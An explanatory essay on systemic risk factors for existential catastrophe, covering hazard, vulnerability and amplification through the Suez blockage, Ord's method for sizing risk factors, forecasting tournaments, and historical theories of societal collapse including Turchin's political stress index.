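# Systemic risk factors for existential catastrophe: how to identify them, map their feedback loops and monitor them as AI advances

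## What a systemic risk factor is and how it differs from a direct threat

A systemic risk factor for existential catastrophe is a condition in the world's political, economic, ecological or technical systems that makes the destruction of humanity's future more likely, whether or not it could cause that destruction by itself. The usual example is hostility between great powers, which kills nobody on its own but makes nuclear war more likely and cooperation against a pandemic harder. Nuclear war and pandemics are direct threats, which risk researchers call hazards.

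The 2021 Suez Canal blockage shows how a hazard and the system it strikes contribute separately to the damage. On 23 March the Ever Given, a 400-metre container ship, lost manoeuvrability in high winds and wedged its bow in the canal bank. That stretch of the canal has a single lane, so all traffic stopped until salvage crews refloated the ship on 29 March. More than 430 ships waited at the two entrances, according to Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Blockage of the Suez Canal, March 2021*, and the blockage held up about $9 billion of trade a day.

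The grounding was the hazard, the event that directly set off the harm. Vulnerability is the property of a system that determines how large a disaster a given hazard produces. World trade was vulnerable because it relied on the canal, which carried around 13% of that trade (World Economic Forum, 2021), and the route round Africa adds seven to ten days. *The Importance of the Suez Canal for Global Energy Flow* notes that pandemic lockdowns had already disrupted supply chains. Amplification is the process by which a hazard goes on to do far more damage than its direct impact. Each day of delay tied up another 0.5% of the world's shipping capacity, and weeks later the delayed ships arrived in bunches at already crowded European ports.

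The $9 billion is the value of the goods delayed, most of which arrived. The canal cleared its backlog by 3 April, and the 27 ships that diverted round Africa reached port at about the same time as if they had waited. Oil prices barely moved. *Grounded Vessel Refloated and Underway*, a bulletin from the consultancy Crisis24, attributes this to weak demand, large inventories and a pipeline from the Gulf of Suez to the Mediterranean. So the same trading system amplified the shock in one place and damped it in another. The case demonstrates a mechanism at small scale, but it is not evidence that a blocked canal could threaten civilisation.

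### The outcomes

A global catastrophe is a worldwide disaster, here taken to mean one that kills at least 10% of the world's population, roughly 800 million people today. A nuclear war would qualify if its smoke cooled the climate and caused a billion people to starve.

Societal collapse has many definitions. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) proposes defining global collapse as a rapid move to a state in which the global system can no longer provide for the material subsistence of most people. A worldwide loss of fertiliser and farm machinery would qualify if no substitutes were available.

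An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Examples would be a pandemic that left no survivors or a world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow. Much current usage comes from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). *What is existential security* reports that Ord defines existential risk by the threat to humanity's long-term potential and includes three forms: extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia.

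That definition requires a value judgement about which futures are bad enough to count alongside extinction, and people who agree on every fact may still disagree about that. Arnscheidt and colleagues avoid the term for this reason and write about global catastrophe, collapse and extinction instead. Their work therefore doesn't assess whether a catastrophe would be existential, and anyone who uses it for that purpose has to make the argument about permanence themselves.

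### Conditions, events and feedbacks

"Risk factor" describes a role, and one thing can play two roles. An underfunded public health service is a plain risk factor, since an outbreak spreads further before anyone responds. Climate change is harder to place: it is a hazard where heat kills people and crops fail, and a risk factor where it leaves governments poorer and less able to handle a war. An assessor who lists it under both headings has to keep the two contributions apart or count the same deaths twice. (Ord's way of sizing a factor, by how far total existential risk would fall without it, belongs to the next section.)

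Calling a condition a precursor is a weaker claim than calling it a risk factor. It means only that observers found the condition before a catastrophe, and the condition may have been a cause, a symptom or a coincidence. The Ever Given was sailing at about 13.5 knots before it ran aground in the Suez Canal, where the normal speed is 7.5 to 8.5 knots. We can't tell from the timing alone whether the speed helped to ground the ship. It may have, or the crew may have sped up to keep steering in the wind, in which case the speed was a symptom of the same gusts.

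A stress is a slow pressure that weakens a system. Cascade Institute's *Introduction to Polycrisis Analysis Guide* (2024) gives rising inequality and climate heating as examples. A trigger is a fast event that tips the weakened system into crisis, such as an assassination or a major bankruptcy. *Global polycrisis* (Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues, 2024) argues that a global crisis needs both. It uses the term "polycrisis" when crises in several global systems are causally entangled and do more harm together than they would separately. Under the accumulative AI risk hypothesis, many smaller disruptions similarly erode resilience until a trigger causes unrecoverable collapse.

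Triggers are largely random in time and place, according to the Cascade Institute's *Global Systemic Stresses Report* (2025), whereas stresses build over years or decades and analysts can track and model them. Monitoring stresses can therefore show that the world has become more vulnerable to a trigger, but can rarely predict when one will occur.

Feedback can turn a disturbance into a crisis or absorb it. In an amplifying feedback, a change causes more of the same change. For example, when food prices rise and governments respond by restricting exports, the restrictions usually push prices up further. A stabilising feedback counteracts a change, as when a shortage raises the price of a good and the higher price draws in new supply. Mathematicians call amplifying feedback positive and stabilising feedback negative, but the terms don't mean good and bad. Stabilising feedbacks can hold a bad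 state in place. Arnscheidt and colleagues give the example of the fossil fuel industry, where subsidies and decades of disinformation have helped to preserve the existing energy system.

A tipping point is a threshold past which a small change produces a large, self-sustaining shift that is hard to reverse. According to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025), coral reefs have already passed their tipping point and may stop functioning within a decade.

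### Four ways the global system contributes to risk

Early work on global catastrophe tended to treat risk as a list of hazards, such as asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war. Arnscheidt and colleagues instead divide risk into four components (hazards, vulnerability, amplification and latent risk) and argue that all four arise largely inside the global system. They define the global system as the worldwide network of economic, social, political and cultural relations, together with the materials people extract and move.

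Even the hazards are mostly human-made. States built the nuclear arsenals, companies extract fossil fuels because it is profitable, and commercial and geopolitical rivalry drives AI development. Arnscheidt and colleagues trace this to a general feature of complex adaptive systems, meaning systems whose large-scale patterns emerge from many local interactions. Selection acts on individual firms and states, so behaviour that benefits them spreads whether or not it benefits the whole system. A risk factor can therefore raise the risk of catastrophe long before any hazard exists, by giving people reasons to create one.

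In their account, three trends have raised vulnerability: tighter global connections, less diversity (food production relies on a few staple grains, companies and countries) and dependence on technology that no single person fully understands. They illustrate the effect of connection with a borrowed thought experiment. If a hundred ladders leaning against a wall are tied together, each is much less likely to fall, but if one falls, they all do. Trade similarly helps most of the time by making up local shortfalls, but it also carries failures across borders. This makes a measure such as trade volume hard for an assessor to interpret as a danger sign, because it may indicate lower risk from small shocks and higher risk from large ones at the same time.

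To separate vulnerability from amplification, Arnscheidt and colleagues picture a ball resting in a valley. The ball is the state of the world, and the valley is the range of conditions from which it returns to normal. A hazard pushes the ball. The effect of a small push dies away, but a push over the ridge sends the ball towards another valley, and the system's own feedbacks drive it down the slope. Vulnerability depends on how shallow the first valley is, how strongly the feedbacks drive the descent, and how bad conditions are at the bottom. A stress slowly fills in the first valley. Arnscheidt and colleagues call the picture vastly oversimplified and add that amplification does not require a ridge. Two hazards that strike together can do more harm than they would separately, and one hazard can set off another.

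Latent risk, the least familiar component, is risk that people create now but that stays dormant until conditions change. The standard example is stratospheric aerosol injection, a proposal to cool the planet by spreading reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. If governments adopted it and kept emitting greenhouse gases, temperatures would stay down and the world would look safer by the usual measures, but they would have created a latent risk. The particles fall out of the air fairly quickly, while the carbon dioxide stays. If the injections suddenly stopped, the warming they had masked would arrive very fast, an effect researchers call termination shock.

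A war or an economic collapse could ground the aircraft used for solar geoengineering, and rapid warming would then hit a world already in trouble. This coupling is why latent risk belongs in an assessment. Arnscheidt and colleagues concede that one could describe the same thing as hazards and vulnerabilities interacting over time. The separate term is still useful because an inventory of present conditions would miss the danger.

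The framework is a synthesis and reports no new data. Its claim that the three trends make global catastrophe more likely rests on theory and on smaller disruptions like the Suez blockage. The paper also acknowledges that talk of "the system" can hide the people responsible, and that any scheme built on hazards is poorly suited to slow dangers that trigger one another. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) describes another way to divide risk, into hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response. Arnscheidt and colleagues include exposure in vulnerability, arguing that something like the air traffic network can expose everyone to a local outbreak. The choice matters little as long as an assessment uses one scheme throughout.

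### When a collapse becomes existential

In *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, Maheshwari recalls a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a nuclear war kills 99% of the world's population. The war would far exceed the threshold for a global catastrophe. About 80 million people would survive, and whether the war was also an existential catastrophe would depend on what they and their descendants could do next.

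Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in their preprint *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that recovery in this sense need not reproduce today's institutions or technologies; it requires only that enough capacity for a viable human future survives or can be restored. A collapse counts as existential only if something permanently prevents even that recovery.

Lack of energy is the most discussed barrier to rebuilding industry. Cheap fossil fuel may have driven the industrial revolution through an amplifying loop, in which each gain in energy helped people extract more of it. People have since burned most of the easily accessible deposits, so survivors who had lost advanced technology might be unable to restart this loop. But they would inherit written knowledge and refined metal that the first industrialists lacked, and nobody has shown whether these advantages would make up for the depleted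 fuel.

Lost skills could block recovery as well. Societies that adopt a complex technology often let the infrastructure and know-how of the simpler one disappear, so they may be unable to return to it. Population is a third obstacle, because small, scattered groups can fall below the number they need to cooperate effectively. Arnscheidt and colleagues note that this number may be much higher than genetics alone would suggest. Below it, a population can dwindle to extinction on a planet that is still habitable. Continuing damage, such as a disrupted climate, would make each of these obstacles worse. A catastrophe can also become permanent without a collapse, if a regime that nobody can remove blocks recovery by political means.

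How likely any of this is remains guesswork. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) models civilisations that collapse and rebuild. In its scenarios, even a civilisation with a modest stock of resources can persist through repeated collapses if each recovery partly replenishes that stock. But the replenishment rate is an assumption set for each scenario, and the model provides no evidence about which rate is realistic for Earth.

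### What the evidence stands in for

Nobody has observed an existential catastrophe, but nobody would have survived an extinction to record it, so the absence of one from human history is only weak evidence that the probability is low. Analysts therefore use substitutes, each for a different missing observation.

Researchers can use past regional collapses to study how societies break down, including how revenue, food supply and authority fail together. Among the substitutes for evidence of a global collapse, only these have real outcomes. But most of those societies were agrarian, and they had neighbours who could supply seed, techniques or new rulers. A global collapse would leave no such neighbours, so the historical record is much better evidence of how collapses begin than of whether the world would recover from one.

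Researchers use near misses and disasters that stopped short of global catastrophe to estimate how often triggers occur and how strong the last barriers are. COVID-19 is a common choice, and Jehn and colleagues describe it as one of the closest recent events to a global catastrophe. It killed well under 1% of the world's population. Applying its lessons to a disaster that kills 10% means assuming that institutions that were strained but kept working during COVID-19 would do the same in a far larger disaster.

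Nobody can run an experiment to see what causes a collapse, so researchers use simulation models, which can show that a set of assumed links would be enough to produce one. They also rely on expert judgement in place of observed frequencies. 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* reports that Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe this century at one in six, but he had no past cases to count. Asking more experts does not solve this problem. *What could go wrong?* describes the World Economic Forum's 2025 survey of 900 experts, which covered global risks over two and ten years. The survey records what worries informed people and does not estimate the probability of permanent ruin.

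Sienicki and Sienicki note that evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole pathway, so a chain of these substitutes should not be treated as proof. For example, a good study of how grain shortages spread is evidence about amplification but not about recovery.

### The analyst's task

An assessment starts by defining the outcome, which includes judging which losses count as existential. The analyst then estimates how much each condition adds to the probability of that outcome, and checks the estimates against the historical record and published lists of risk factors. The next step is to map the feedbacks that connect the conditions, test them in models, and work out where AI strengthens or weakens them. Only then can the analyst choose indicators, which are quantities measured repeatedly to track a risk factor or the strength of a loop. The last step is to decide in advance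 who does what when an indicator changes.

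## Estimating how much a condition adds to existential risk

The usual way to size a risk factor comes from Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020). An analyst estimates the total probability of existential catastrophe over some period, normally a century, with the factor at its present level, and then subtracts the total probability with the factor at its minimum:

*contribution of a factor = total risk at its present level − total risk at its minimum*

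Ord took the idea from public health, where researchers count deaths from each disease but also ask how much illness would disappear if nobody smoked. Great-power war could do damage through many hazards, much as smoking does through many diseases. Measuring a factor's effect in percentage points of existential risk lets an analyst compare it directly with a hazard. Asteroids, for example, account for far less than one percentage point. In *#72*, a podcast interview (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord complains that people who worry about existential risk admire anyone working on asteroids but overlook those trying to calm relations between the US and China.

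A security factor is a condition that lowers existential risk. Its potential is how much total risk would fall if the factor rose from its present level to the highest level it could reach. For example, the Biological Weapons Convention had four employees in 2020. If proper staffing would cut total risk from 10% to 9.9%, the potential is 0.1 percentage points. That figure leaves out the protection the treaty already gives, which an analyst would estimate by comparing today's risk with the risk if the treaty didn't exist.

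The estimate requires defining each factor's minimum level. For great-power war, the minimum is clearly no such war, but it's much less obvious what zero inequality or zero bad governance would look like. Broad factors also get large estimates simply because they include more, so almost anyone will estimate a larger contribution from "bad governance" than from "weak pandemic surveillance".

The present level may be uncertain too. When Ord wrote his book, climate scientists put climate sensitivity (the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide) at a likely 1.5°C to 4.5°C, with about a one-in-six chance that it was higher. Ord later said that a lot of the existential risk came from the high end. An analyst therefore has to average the risk over the full range of possible values, because using only the central value would miss much of the contribution.

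### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a great-power war this century is 25%, and that existential risk is 8% in a century without such a war and 16% with one. Total risk is then 0.75 × 8% + 0.25 × 16% = 10%. If great-power war were impossible, total risk would be 8%, so war contributes 2 percentage points.

This assumes that war causes the whole gap between 8% and 16%. But the hostility that makes war likely also pushes governments to rush dangerous weapons programmes, and it would continue to do so even if a treaty ruled out war. If half of the gap comes from hostility, the treaty would cut the risk from 16% to 12% in centuries that would otherwise have had a war. Total risk would then be 0.75 × 8% + 0.25 × 12% = 9%. Preventing war would therefore lower total risk from 10% to 9%, half the reduction given by simple subtraction.

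The contributions of several factors can also sum to more than the total risk. Suppose that 6 of the 10 points come from scenarios in which a nuclear war causes a famine that becomes unrecoverable because no government has an emergency food plan. Preventing the war would remove 6 points, and so would having the food plans. These contributions add up to 12 points, but doing both would still remove only 6. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the factors overlap, so eliminating one removes risk that eliminating the other would have removed.

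Contributions estimated separately can also add up to too little. If either of two conditions would be enough to cause a catastrophe, removing only one doesn't reduce the risk, so each appears to contribute zero. To find out what a set of measures would achieve, an analyst therefore has to estimate the risk with all of them in place instead of adding up the separate contributions.

### What researchers estimate for great-power war

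Ord guesses that removing the possibility of great-power war would eliminate about a tenth of existential risk over the next century, or about 1.7 percentage points of his one-in-six total. He reasons that governments would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. He did not use a model to arrive at the tenth, and he made the estimate before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which he has since said changed the situation.

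80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict*, a profile by the researcher Stephen Clare, has a longer derivation. It starts from the historical rate of great-power war, about two a century for the past 500 years. At that rate, or 2% a year, the chance of at least one such war in the next 80 years would be about 80%. The chance of 80 years without one would be about 20%, so the roughly 80 years of great-power peace since 1945 are only weak evidence that war has become rarer. Clare allows for the possibility that nuclear deterrence, trade and democracy have lowered the rate, and estimates about a one-in-three chance of a great-power war before 2050.

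It is hard to estimate how large a war could get, because most stay small. Clare draws on a statistical model that the political scientist Bear Braumoeller fitted to battle deaths in wars since 1816. The model implies that any given war has at least a one in 3,300 chance of causing human extinction, so fifty wars in a century would carry a risk of about 1.5%. Clare thinks this is too high, because the model extrapolates to a war more than 100 times larger than the Second World War, and leaders would have strong reasons to stop before then. Other errors make the estimate too low, since the data leave out civilian deaths and include wars fought with cannons and horses.

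Clare's other calculation adds up the risks from different kinds of weapons and warfare. He starts with 80,000 Hours' estimate that the direct existential risk from nuclear weapons over the next 100 years is about 0.01%, and assigns half of that to escalation through a major conflict. He then assumes that conventional war, biological weapons, AI and future weapons each add about the same 0.005%, for a total of 0.025%. Because four of the five figures are placeholders copied from the nuclear one, the total is closer to a lower bound than to a measurement.

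He uses these to estimate a 0.025% to 1% chance of an extinction-level war this century. He guesses that lasting damage from smaller wars adds roughly the same amount, so the total chance of serious damage to the long-term future is 0.05% to 2%, a 40-fold range.

Ord's 1.7 points fall inside that range, but this is weak confirmation. Clare counts only catastrophes that follow directly from a war, while Ord also counts the peacetime effects of the threat of war, which could be large. For example, the Soviet Union went on developing biological weapons for decades after it signed the treaty against them, and accidental releases killed dozens of people without any war between the superpowers. If the direct risk is near the bottom of Clare's range, about 1.6 of Ord's 1.7 points would have to come from these peacetime effects, which neither of them estimates separately.

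### Asking forecasters conditional questions

Analysts can't look up figures like the 8% and 16% in the worked example, so they have to ask forecasters for them. Each forecaster estimates the chance of war, the chance of catastrophe if there is a war, and the chance of catastrophe if there isn't. It is worth asking separately for the overall chance of catastrophe, because it has to equal the weighted average of the last two estimates. Someone who answers 25%, 16% and 8% but puts the overall risk at 5% has made a mistake, because those answers imply 10%.

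Forecasting tournaments normally reward accuracy, which doesn't work for extinction because nobody would be alive to receive the reward. The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies forecasting methods, partly addressed this problem in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. For questions it couldn't score in time, it rewarded participants for predicting other participants' answers. The 169 participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier tournaments. They first forecast alone, then debated in teams, initially with experts and superforecasters in separate teams and later in mixed ones.

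The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, the figures were 20% and 9%. The gap barely narrowed after months of argument with rewards for persuasive reasoning.

By 2025 the institute could score some of the short-range questions. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more. But participants' accuracy on those questions had no clear relation to how likely they thought extinction was, so we can't use the scores to decide which group to believe about 2100.

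Forecasters in the tournament mostly gave unconditional probabilities, which don't show how much a factor adds to the risk. The institute's 2024 conditional-trees study comes closer to measuring this. A conditional tree is a branching set of questions in which each forecast depends on how earlier questions turn out. Researchers interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters about which future events would most change their minds on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated the chance of extinction under each possible answer. The researchers scored each question by its value of information, which measures how much a forecaster expects the answer to improve the final estimate. The average question due to resolve by 2030 scored about nine times higher than popular AI questions from existing forecasting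 platforms.

The panel had only eight people, and a question can be informative without being about a cause of the risk. In the worked example, news that a war had begun would raise the estimate from 10% to 16%, whether the war created the extra danger or only revealed how hostile the great powers had become. A conditional tree is therefore useful for choosing what to monitor but a poor guide to what to prevent. To estimate how much a factor adds to the risk, the elicitor should ask what the risk would be if an unexpected treaty made great-power war impossible tomorrow and left everything else unchanged. This is harder to answer, but it gives the number required for Ord's formula.

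### Errors that distort a contribution

The error in the treaty example is confounding, because hostility raises both the chance of war and the chance of catastrophe by other routes. Historical data can't do much to separate the effect of war from the effect of hostility, because the great powers that fought each other were usually hostile.

Another mistake is to count a mediator and its cause separately. A mediator is a step through which a cause acts. For example, hostility does some of its harm by leading to war. Suppose hostility adds 3 points of risk, 2 of them through war. An analyst who lists hostility at 3 and war at 2 and adds them gets 5, but removing both would lower the risk by only 3. An analyst who instead holds the chance of war fixed finds that hostility adds only 1 point, which is too low as an estimate of what better relations would achieve. Drawing a diagram of what causes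 what before making the estimates prevents both errors.

Some factors can either raise or lower existential risk. 80,000 Hours cites researchers who argue that larger nuclear arsenals make great-power war less likely but much worse if it happens, so their net effect could be to raise or lower existential risk. Economic growth may be similar. Stagnation could make politics more vicious, while very fast growth could bring dangerous technologies before anyone has learned to govern them. If the safest level of a factor lies between its present level and its minimum, comparing only those two levels would miss it.

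It is easy to overestimate how much risk comes from several things going wrong at once. In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Ord imagines a one-in-20 chance of extreme climate change that makes an existential natural pandemic ten times likelier. He puts the baseline for such a pandemic at about one in 10,000 per century, so the combination adds less than 0.005 percentage points. A factor adds far more risk when it acts on the largest hazards. Ord puts the risk from AI at 10% and from engineered pandemics at one in 30. If the ordinary strain that climate change puts on governments makes both a tenth more likely than they would otherwise be, it adds about 1.2 points, slightly above his rough guess of 0.1 to 1 for climate change as a risk factor.

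Ord's pandemic arithmetic also treats the two disasters as nearly independent, though he grants that a strong enough correlation would change the result. Arnscheidt and colleagues argue that most hazards arise from the same global system, which is a reason to expect correlation. Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk think climate change is a much larger risk than Ord does, largely because of such indirect effects. Ord said in an interview that he'd welcome their scariest worked cases.

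Finally, almost any social ill can be called a risk factor. Better education and less corruption would each plausibly lower existential risk a little. Ord calls his own concept dangerous because it lets people relabel whatever they already wanted to work on. A large factor can also be a bad target if so many things affect it that one more project hardly changes it. An assessor can guard against relabeling by requiring a named hazard, a causal path from the condition to that hazard, and a rough size for each step. "Inequality weakens society" would not pass, but the claim that inequality lowers compliance with quarantine and so raises the death toll of an engineered pandemic is at least specific enough to dispute.

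### Whether the numbers are good enough to use

Critics of such estimates have a strong case. In Philip Tetlock's studies of political forecasting, experts often did worse than simple rules, and there is little evidence that anyone can forecast accurately more than about five years ahead. People who estimate existential risk over a century also get no feedback on their accuracy. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice* lists two further problems: how to estimate a causal effect that has little or no precedent, and how to account for correlation between risk factors.

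Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, open with Carl Sagan's demand that apocalyptic predictions meet higher standards of evidence than other claims. They compare the available methods, from extrapolation to expert surveys, and conclude that none is best for every purpose. Their sharper complaint is that researchers keep citing badly made estimates when better methods exist. (*Democratising Risk* adds the charge that the field may recommend harmful responses.)

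The usual reply is that setting priorities requires only a ranking, which needs less precision than a forecast. Ord's estimates are better suited to ranking than to any other use. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his caveat that they show the right order of magnitude, and he says they could be three times too high or too low.

Whether rough estimates can support a ranking depends on what is being ranked. Ord puts the risk from all natural hazards together at about 0.01%. Even the bottom of Clare's range for great-power war, 0.05%, is five times that, so war ranks above natural hazards whether one uses Ord's figure for war or Clare's. The ranking of war above climate change is less secure. If Ord's figures could be off by a factor of three either way, his estimate for war runs from about 0.6 to 5 percentage points and his estimate for climate change from about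 0.03 to 3. These ranges overlap heavily, so an assessor shouldn't put much weight on the order.

If Ord overestimates every risk by the same proportion, correcting the error shrinks every factor's contribution but doesn't change the ranking. Disagreement about a particular hazard can change it. Suppose one factor works mainly by making an AI catastrophe more likely and another mainly by making nuclear war more likely. Someone who thinks AI is the larger danger will rank the first factor higher, and someone who thinks nuclear war is the larger danger may rank it lower, even if they agree completely about how strongly each factor acts. Recording the size of the hazard separately from the proportion by which the factor raises it lets a reader who rejects one estimate still use the other.

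Spending part of a budget on general resilience, such as food reserves and preserved knowledge, is sensible because it would help against disasters that nobody has thought of. Some critics would do this instead of estimating probabilities. But anyone choosing between a food reserve and a seed bank still has to judge which losses are more likely, and writing that judgement down makes it easier to correct.

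A factor's contribution also measures the benefit of removing it completely, which nobody can do with great-power war. Clare's best guess is that lowering the chance of conflict by a given amount is at least ten times harder than lowering a specific risk, such as that of a biological catastrophe, by the same amount. A factor could therefore rank first by contribution and still be a poor use of additional funding.

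## What preceded past societal collapses

Anyone who looks at what preceded the famous collapses will find inequality, corruption and bad harvests, because most societies have had these most of the time. To learn whether a condition makes collapse more likely, an analyst also has to count the societies that had the condition and survived.

To know whether collapse was more common after drought, we also need to count droughts in the states that survived. Suppose 40 of 200 states collapsed, and 30 of those 40 had suffered a severe drought in the previous 50 years. If 120 of the 160 survivors had been through similar droughts, then one in five states collapsed whether or not there was a drought. If only 40 of the survivors had, then 30 of the 70 drought-hit states collapsed (43%), compared with 10 of the other 130 (8%).

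The analyst also has to define collapse before choosing cases, because the definition determines which societies count as survivors. Rome's change from republic to empire ended a form of government, but the Roman state kept growing. The analyst also needs independent evidence that the condition came before the outcome. Abandoned fields may look like the cause of a civil war when the war actually drove the farmers away.

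### The main accounts of collapse

The anthropologist Joseph Tainter's *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988) defines collapse as a rapid, substantial loss of an established level of social and political complexity. Complexity here means specialised roles, layers of administration and their supporting infrastructure. Societies add complexity to solve problems. For example, a kingdom short of grain digs canals and appoints officials to run them. People tend to start with the solutions that yield the most for the resources they use, so later ones yield less for the same resources.

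Suppose a kingdom's first thousand officials secure 10,000 extra tonnes of grain a year and consume 2,000. The next thousand secure 3,000 tonnes and the third thousand only 1,000, while each group consumes as much as the first. The administration still secures more grain than it consumes, but the last thousand officials are a net loss. As such losses accumulate, the kingdom's reserves shrink and its taxpayers gain less from staying loyal, until it collapses under a shock it would once have survived. In Tainter's reading of Rome, captured treasure paid for the early conquests, but later emperors had to fund the defence of a long frontier from each year's harvest, and they reduced the silver in the coinage to pay the army.

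Nobody has a good measure of the return on complexity for a whole society, which makes it easy to conclude that returns were falling after learning that the society collapsed. Tainter also accepts that a new source of energy can raise returns again, so falling returns don't determine when a society will collapse.

Structural-demographic theory, which the sociologist Jack Goldstone developed and Peter Turchin extended, focuses on conflict inside the state. *Crises Averted* (Hoyer, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical sequence. Population keeps growing after the economy slows, so wages fall. Landowners and employers profit from the cheap labour, and more families become rich enough to seek high office, but the number of posts hardly changes. This surplus of contenders is called elite overproduction. The wealthy also keep their taxes low, which leaves the state too poor to relieve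 hardship or put down revolts. Each failure reduces public trust and weakens the state further. *Humanity's Endgame* (Wismayer) reports that people who had failed the civil service examinations led several rebellions in imperial China.

Environmental accounts of collapse start with a drought, an eruption or exhausted soil. Harvests fail, food prices rise, and a state that collects taxes in grain loses revenue just when it needs to feed people and pay soldiers. But some states came through severe droughts. The archaeologist Tim Kohler says in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) that such events are often just triggers, whose effect depends on a society's internal dynamics. Hoyer, Bennett and colleagues likewise argue in *Navigating polycrisis* (2023) that social structures can help a society adapt to a climate shock or push it towards collapse.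 Wismayer notes that later research has contradicted the best-known story of environmental self-destruction, Jared Diamond's account of deforestation on Rapa Nui (Easter Island).

Kemp (2025) argues in *Goliath's Curse* that inequality and extraction are central to societal collapse. He calls states and empires "Goliaths" because rulers built them on the threat of violence. In his account, they grow where rulers can seize and store resources such as grain, where a small group can monopolise weapons such as bronze ones, and where people cannot easily leave, which he calls "caged land". He argues that inequality and extraction later make these states fragile, because elites take more, fight one another over the proceeds and exhaust the land and the population, while ordinary people have little reason to defend a state that exploits them.

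Kemp and the structural-demographic researchers disagree about the role of inequality. An opinion piece published by Philea (2023), a European association of foundations, draws on Turchin's side. It treats inequality as a reliable proxy for falling living standards and elite overproduction, which it regards as the actual drivers of crisis. The disagreement matters little for monitoring, since both sides would watch inequality, but it matters more for policy. If a government redistributed wealth but left just as many ambitious people competing for the same posts, Kemp's account would predict a safer society, while structural-demographic theory would predict much less improvement.

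### The political stress index

Turchin combines the three structural-demographic pressures in one number:

*political stress index = mass mobilisation potential × elite mobilisation potential × state fiscal distress*

*Ages of Discord* (2016) calculates its political stress index by multiplying three components: mass mobilisation potential, elite mobilisation potential and state fiscal distress. Mass mobilisation potential rises when wages lag behind the economy, and when more of the population is urban and in its twenties. Elite mobilisation potential rises when more elites compete for each post and when their incomes are squeezed. State fiscal distress combines public debt with distrust of government. If each component rises by 50%, the index rises to about 3.4 times its old value (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5), whereas an index that added them would rise by only 50%.

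The argument for multiplying the pressures is that each depends on the others for its full effect. Angry people without leaders tend to produce local riots, and rival elites without followers produce palace coups, but a solvent and trusted government can usually deal with either. Multiplying captures this because one component near zero keeps the whole index low.

This is a good argument for some kind of interaction, but not specifically for a plain product. Multiplying gives every component equal weight, so a doubling of fiscal distress exactly cancels a halving of elite competition. It also requires each scale to have a meaningful zero. If distrust rises from 1 to 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, the index doubles. If the researcher had numbered the same answers from 1 to 5, distrust would have risen from 2 to 3 and the index would have risen by 50%. To justify the product, someone would have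 to show that it predicts unrest better than a sum does in cases that weren't used to build the index.

Researchers choose the measures to suit each society. For the United States they have used real wages to track living standards, but where few people worked for wages, access to farmland was more informative. Researchers can therefore use the index to follow one society over time, but its values for two societies aren't directly comparable. Choosing measures case by case also makes it easier to find one that fits a known crisis.

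In 2010 Turchin forecast that 2020 would bring crises across the Global North, and *Crises Averted*, which he co-wrote, counts this as a success. A single forecast about so many countries and kinds of trouble is modest support for the theory. Hoyer and colleagues accept that the theory can predict only a rising chance of crisis, not its form or severity.

### Whether states become more fragile with age

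If states slowly decay from within, their risk of ending should rise with age. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) tests this using survival analysis, a method from medicine and engineering. For all the states that reached a given age, it estimates the chance of ending soon afterwards. If age makes no difference, that chance stays constant. At a constant 0.5% a year, for example, about 61% of states would survive their first century, and about 61% of those would survive their second.

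Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) summarises a study of 324 states that existed between 2000 BC and AD 1800, taken from the Mortality of States dataset (MOROS), and 291 political units from Seshat, a databank of historical societies. In both datasets, the risk of termination rose over the first two centuries and then stayed high. An earlier study of 42 empires had found a constant risk, but a gradual rise would be easy to miss in a sample that small.

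Kemp (2024) explains in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* that a state's "termination" date may mark the breakdown of a whole society, a change of political form or one ruling family replacing another. *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes*, an article by the researchers reprinted in the Bangladesh Post, reports that the ageing pattern also appears when dynasties are excluded. This partly addresses the problem, but the remaining terminations still mix collapses with milder changes.

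The selection of states for MOROS may also be biased. One criterion was authority that could function without relying on a ruler's charisma. A conqueror's realm that fell apart when he died would often fail this test, and leaving out such cases makes young states look safer than they were. The plateau after two centuries may instead have occurred because the most fragile states had already ended, which would stop the average risk from rising even if each surviving state continued to weaken.

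If the ageing is real, something erodes states over roughly 200 years. The researchers suggest inequality, extractive institutions, elite conflict and environmental damage, but we can't tell which from the lifespans alone. Archaeological data from Pueblo farming societies do show slower recovery from successive crises. Stronger neighbours also annexed many states. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* (Bennett, 2022) describes a simulation in which internal structural-demographic collapse ended only 30% of states and growing rivals annexed the rest.

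### How much crises vary

To look beyond the few collapses that are usually studied, Hoyer, Holder and colleagues (2025), in *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way*, built CrisisDB, a database of 168 crises from prehistory to the industrial era. They recorded consequences such as civil war, epidemics and constitutional reform in the same way for each crisis. They found that these consequences were uncorrelated with one another and largely unpredictable, and concluded that there was no typical crisis.

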